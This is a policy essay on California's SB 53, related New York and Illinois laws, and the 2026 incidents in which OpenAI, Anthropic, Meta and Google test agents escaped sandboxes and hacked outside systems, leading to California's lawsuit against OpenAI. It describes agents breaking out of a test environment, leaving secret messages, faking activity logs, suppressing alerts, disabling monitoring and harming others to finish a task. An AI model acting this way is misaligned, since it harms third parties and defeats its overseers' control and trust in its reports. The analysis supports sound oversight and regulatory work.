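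Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low floor: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Legislators could raise the floor without writing the safety rules themselves. They could require each transparency report to give a result for every threshold in the company's framework or state that the company did not assess it. They could also require companies to publish a weakened rule before releasing a model under it. Either change would have made the OpenAI dispute much easier to resolve.

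In August 2026, OpenAI also urged California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request came a month after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). SB 53 did not cover the attack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Newsom had earlier vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, called the narrower approach a mistake.

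### Models that a company keeps to itself

SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model to others, so a company need not publish one for a model that only its own staff use. Such a model may still write the company's code, run its experiments and have access to its most sensitive systems. The attorney general alleges that the models OpenAI is developing are "drastically more advanced" than those on the market.

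The internal-use summaries are supposed to give the state some view of these models. A large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. On the default schedule, a company would have sent at least three summaries by December 2026.

A candid summary could warn officials that a company was relying on a model that could evade the company's monitoring, months before anyone outside could use the model. But the company decides how to do the assessment and how much detail to include in the summary. OpenAI says its framework covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. A model that could help design a weapon but showed no sign of evading monitoring might not get a full assessment until OpenAI prepared to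 release it.

The public cannot see the summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law, and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to see them. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report, but it will cover only critical safety incidents. The statute expressly allows officials to send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature and the governor, but that provision does not cover the summaries. According to the Assembly's analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish their assessments of internal models.

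Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a description of how a model defeated its monitoring could help people attack the company's systems. That reason hardly applies to basic facts, such as how many companies have filed summaries or whether any of them reported a model above its highest threshold. The office could publish those facts without identifying a company.

For now, outsiders depend mainly on what a developer chooses to announce. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in its unreleased model Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before. The Astra card, published in September, added that OpenAI had encrypted copies of the model, restricted its early use by staff and paused internal work that did not meet the new safeguards. These disclosures were unusually prompt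 and detailed, but Astra was about to become a product. OpenAI would have had less reason to tell the public about a model it intended to keep for itself.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

Two other states have followed California. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, finds that all three laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027.

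| Law | Shared with SB 53 | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Incident reports within 72 hours, against 15 days for most in California; fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Annual independent audits from 2028, by an auditor that the developer hires |

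The Illinois audits could fill the largest gap in SB 53. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could find out within days whether staff had assigned Astra a tier. A company that operates in both states would probably use one framework, so an Illinois audit could also uncover breaches of the California law.

Congress could override all three laws, and SB 53 includes a clause under which it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

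In June 2026 OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the main state AI laws, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, into federal law. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the proposal came out in the same week as a draft Great American AI Act from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. SB 53 remained in force in November, when Ziosi and colleagues wrote that the federal government was still working through similar questions.

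A single national law would spare companies from meeting three sets of deadlines, but its effect on disclosure would depend largely on who enforced it. If Congress copied SB 53's duties but barred the states from bringing cases, a federal agency would decide whether a company had followed its own framework. California's attorney general could no longer act if that agency chose not to.

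## The Hugging Face attack and California's demand for OpenAI's records

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which became generally available that month, and the other was a more capable research prototype that the company never planned to release. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, and ran them as agents in a test environment that it meant to keep off the internet. The agents got out of that environment, inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to look for them.

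About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet. They downloaded four private code repositories and accessed some internal data. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, and OpenAI said the attack did not affect its own customers' data. Nobody had told the agents to leave the test environment or attack another company.

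### Who knew about the attack, and when

OpenAI's technical report on the attack and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) give the main dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the internet when they are not allowed to |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents in a hacking test, and staff advise that the test can continue |
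| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack and says it has told law enforcement, but does not know whose model was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the attack affected its own data |
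| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the connection and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI acted quickly once it made the connection, telling Hugging Face the same day and the public the next. Its earlier record is much worse. It had seen agents reach the internet about eight weeks before the announcement, and it resumed hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken over one of its own services. The company accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It says the leaders handling incidents did not realise at the time how significant the agents' messages to each other were.

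OpenAI probably couldn't have kept its role secret for long. When the two companies compared findings on 20 July, Hugging Face's investigators had already come across the name of an OpenAI server. So the announcement is weaker evidence of OpenAI's openness than it would be if Hugging Face had had no leads.

The details came out more slowly. OpenAI (2026) called its first account preliminary, and two days later its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the attack, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed there was "no malicious intent" (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). But ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that he wanted OpenAI to release the details for others in the industry to study. By 29 July, Hugging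 Face had published a 23-page report with contributions from OpenAI, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its own announcement (Fortune). OpenAI's technical report followed in August.

It is not publicly known when California's government first heard from OpenAI. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a company spokesperson said OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but did not say which ones. State officials could have first learned of OpenAI's role from the public announcement on 21 July.

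### Whether SB 53 required a report

SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) sets out four kinds of critical safety incident:

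| Kind of incident | Does the attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | No. Nobody has reported an injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No, on the known facts. The agents carried out a cyberattack without supervision, but nobody has reported damage on the scale required |
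| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but nobody has reported an injury |
| A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Possibly |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". He was clearly right about the first and third kinds of incident. He was almost certainly right about the second, because nobody has reported anything close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards that sum.

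The provision on deception is harder to dismiss because it applies even if no one was hurt. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research, the outside investigators, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That is some evidence of deception, but a regulator would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring.

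The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls. KQED's statement that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running therefore seems too broad. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking and describes what the agents did as unintended, so it would have trouble arguing that it designed the test to elicit that behaviour. It also doesn't matter that one of the models was for internal use only, because the state's incident reporting form must include a question about internal use.

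OpenAI's best argument is about catastrophic risk, because stealing the answers to a test is far less harmful than causing $1 billion in damage. However, the legal question is what the deception demonstrates about that risk, and OpenAI itself wrote that the agents' abilities represented "a critical shift in the security landscape". Snow's view matters because his office receives the reports, but no court has ruled on the question.

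If the law applied, the deadline depended on when OpenAI discovered the incident. If that was 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, it had until 4 August. If it was 5 July, when OpenAI found that the agents had taken over an internal service, it had until 20 July. A deadline that starts with discovery gives a company more time if it investigates slowly. The 24-hour rule probably did not apply, since nobody has described an imminent danger to life.

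The public announcement would not have replaced a report to the state. Such a report must explain why the incident qualifies. Members of the public can also file reports, so Hugging Face could have asked the office to consider the attack. Either report would have been confidential, though the state would have drawn on it for its anonymised annual summary.

Late amendments to the law narrowed its definition of a critical safety incident before it passed. They limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm, which excluded many near misses. After the attack, a spokesperson for Governor Newsom said the law "was designed to be updated". But the yearly review it requires covers the definitions of frontier models and developers, and its list of topics does not include this one.

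### From the subpoena to the lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He wanted more details about the security of its models and the risks they pose, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Members of Congress had also demanded records from the company, with little success.

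The state had good reason to want internal records. METR and Redwood had agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed or how effectively it had responded. Their review also started with the events of 26 June, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. Readers could therefore learn a good deal about the agents from the report, but very little about whether OpenAI's staff had ignored warnings.

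On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it oversees, in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint by the California Attorney General contains allegations that no court has yet tested. He alleges that:

- OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing
- the company refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of
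- it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders
- its agents also attacked or gained unauthorised access to other systems, including foreign government databases that hold health information.

The figure of 80 is hard to judge without knowing what it counts. "Lost control" could describe an agent that broke a rule inside OpenAI's own network as well as one that attacked an outside party. In its July update, OpenAI said it had found "a small number of cases" in which models used exposed credentials on other services, and nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack. That statement and the figure of 80 could both be true, especially if OpenAI found more incidents later. A list giving the date and severity of each incident would show whether they are. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley,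 2026) quotes the state's allegation that the company refused to supply such detail.

The alleged redactions are also hard to assess from outside. A company may have good reason to remove a victim's name or details of an unfixed flaw. But OpenAI had already sent these messages to people outside the company, which weakens any case for withholding the full text from a state investigator. A judge could read the originals and decide whether the redactions were justified.

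### Why the state used older laws

Bonta sued under California's unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. He also sued under its public nuisance law, which roughly covers things that endanger a community or interfere with rights its members share. Neither claim depends on SB 53's definition of an incident. If Bonta had sued over a missing incident report, he would have had to contradict the state's emergency officials.

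The older laws also offer stronger remedies. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, while Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). A court order could affect how the company tests its next model, which matters more to public safety than a small fine for past violations.

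The nuisance claim concerns the danger itself. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI can reply that it has since removed the danger. It cut off much of its test environment's internet access on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the prototype. The state would then need to show that OpenAI's current tests still put the public at risk.

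### How safety claims become evidence

The deception claim depends on what OpenAI told people about its safeguards. According to the complaint, the company assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. To prove that these assurances were misleading, the state can compare each one with what OpenAI knew at the time.

OpenAI's technical report supplies part of that comparison by giving dates for the June alert, the decision to let the test continue and the resumption of testing on 7 July. These facts are awkward for a company that promised close oversight, but they don't prove deception. Staff may have misunderstood the alerts, and OpenAI may have believed its assurances when it made them. Internal messages from those weeks would be much better evidence either way, which is partly why the subpoenas matter so much.

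The two sides also differ on how OpenAI found out. The complaint says OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its own accounts, OpenAI says an internal alert on 19 July led it to investigate, and that it then contacted Hugging Face, which helped confirm the connection. Dated alerts and emails could resolve the discrepancy.

Bonta has also used OpenAI's later publications against it. Boone writes that Bonta cited a report from early October in which OpenAI said that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta also cited research from a month later which found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Both came out after the attack, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI knew in July, but they are more useful to the state as evidence that the danger continues.

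OpenAI could also argue that its promises to customers covered only the products they use. The models in the test lacked those products' safeguards, which OpenAI says would have detected the attack. Whether that defence works will depend on the wording of each promise and whether it covered research.

### OpenAI's reply

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem since the attack. He cited the company's technical report, the independent report, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He also said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would keep doing so.

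Pusateri's first point has some merit, because other companies' models had also broken into outside systems. But it is a weak answer to the deception claim, which concerns OpenAI's statements about its own tests. His account of the company's cooperation contradicts the complaint, and the public can't tell which is right without seeing the subpoenas and the responses.

### What other companies disclosed

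OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic says it began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and found all three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified the organisations it could reach, and on 30 July it told the public. The earliest incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

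The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not detected anything, and the company was still trying to contact the third. Anthropic could probably have kept the incidents quiet for much longer, so its announcement is stronger evidence of voluntary candour than OpenAI's, although Anthropic only looked for them because of a competitor's disclosure.

Anthropic described each incident separately, including what the models had accessed. It named the models, except for an unreleased one, but not the victims. It also said it was discussing a review in which METR would have access to all the transcripts. As described, this was a broader offer than OpenAI had made to METR and Redwood, but the review was still only planned at the end of August.

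Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed more than the facts did. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, and stressed that its newest model had stopped once it realised its target was real. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described two alignment problems. The models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. By 9 September the company had added a fourth incident and judged the behaviour misaligned. The early announcement was useful for warning others, but readers had reason to treat the company's first explanation with caution.

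The UK AI Security Institute, rather than Anthropic, disclosed what Mythos 5 had done during the institute's July tests. It did so on 4 August, a week after the tests ended.

In late July, KQED pointed out that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not prove that they had had no such incidents. CNN reported an intrusion by a Meta model in August, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. The Indian Express reported intrusions by Google's Gemini in September, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*. Meta and Google confirmed the intrusions.

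| Company | Public disclosure in 2026 | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | Hugging Face had announced the attack, and OpenAI traced it to its own models |
| Anthropic | 30 July | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Meta | August | Meta confirmed an intrusion |
| Google | September | Google confirmed intrusions at three companies |

The order is weak evidence of which company was most open, because each had different incidents to find. A confirmation shows that an intrusion happened, but judging how promptly a company acted also requires the dates when it found the intrusion and when it told the victim. Anthropic and OpenAI gave both dates.

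OpenAI was not always the first to disclose its incidents either. According to Mission Local, Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI's agents were linked to the hijacking of a German website in May. This was probably the incident involving a wiki in Graz, which the company confirmed the next day and also reported to the European Commission.

### Whether liability discourages candour

A company's lawyers could conclude from the complaint that detailed disclosure carries legal risk. OpenAI published a detailed report, and the state can now use the dates in it to argue that the company missed warnings. A short, vague report would have given an opponent less evidence. The complaint also names only OpenAI, although three other developers had disclosed intrusions.

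That choice has other explanations. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents and a serious breach of another company's systems, and the state alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation. A company that hides an attack also takes a large risk, because the victim, an employee or a journalist may reveal it, and the concealment could then become evidence of deception.

The timing gives little evidence that legal risk has silenced companies so far. OpenAI kept publishing unflattering findings in October and November, after it received the subpoena. But all four companies made their disclosures before the lawsuit, so the disclosures don't show how companies will behave now that California has sued one of them.

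Liability may affect what companies write down and hand over more than what they announce. OpenAI says outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were retained to help its lawyers respond to the attack. American companies often arrange investigations this way, partly because it can help them keep the findings out of court. The arrangement could leave the public with only OpenAI's summary while its lawyers keep the underlying analysis, though it doesn't mean that OpenAI is hiding anything.

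Confidential reporting would address part of the problem. SB 53 already keeps incident reports out of the public records system, which protects a company from embarrassment and keeps its technical details from competitors. But the state can still act on what it learns, so a company worried about a lawsuit may interpret the definition of an incident narrowly.

A *protected* report would also limit how the authorities could use it against the company that filed it. In American aviation, for example, pilots can report mistakes in confidence to NASA, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations, but not for accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI would suit near misses, such as an agent that escapes from a test but harms nobody. If most of OpenAI's 80 incidents were near misses, the state might have learned about them as they happened under such a rule, instead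 of fighting over a list months later.

The protection should cover the report but not the underlying conduct. Otherwise a company could attack another firm by accident, report it and escape responsibility. The state should still be able to subpoena the original logs and messages, and victims should still be able to sue. A company that reports late or leaves out important facts should lose the protection.

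Secrecy could also keep other attacks from being discovered. Anthropic searched its own records because OpenAI had disclosed the attack publicly. If OpenAI had only filed a confidential report with California, Anthropic might not have looked, and the organisations its models had broken into might still not know. A confidential system would therefore need to warn other developers quickly, even if it left out the company's name. It would also have to require developers to directly tell victims, who need to change their passwords and check what the agents took.
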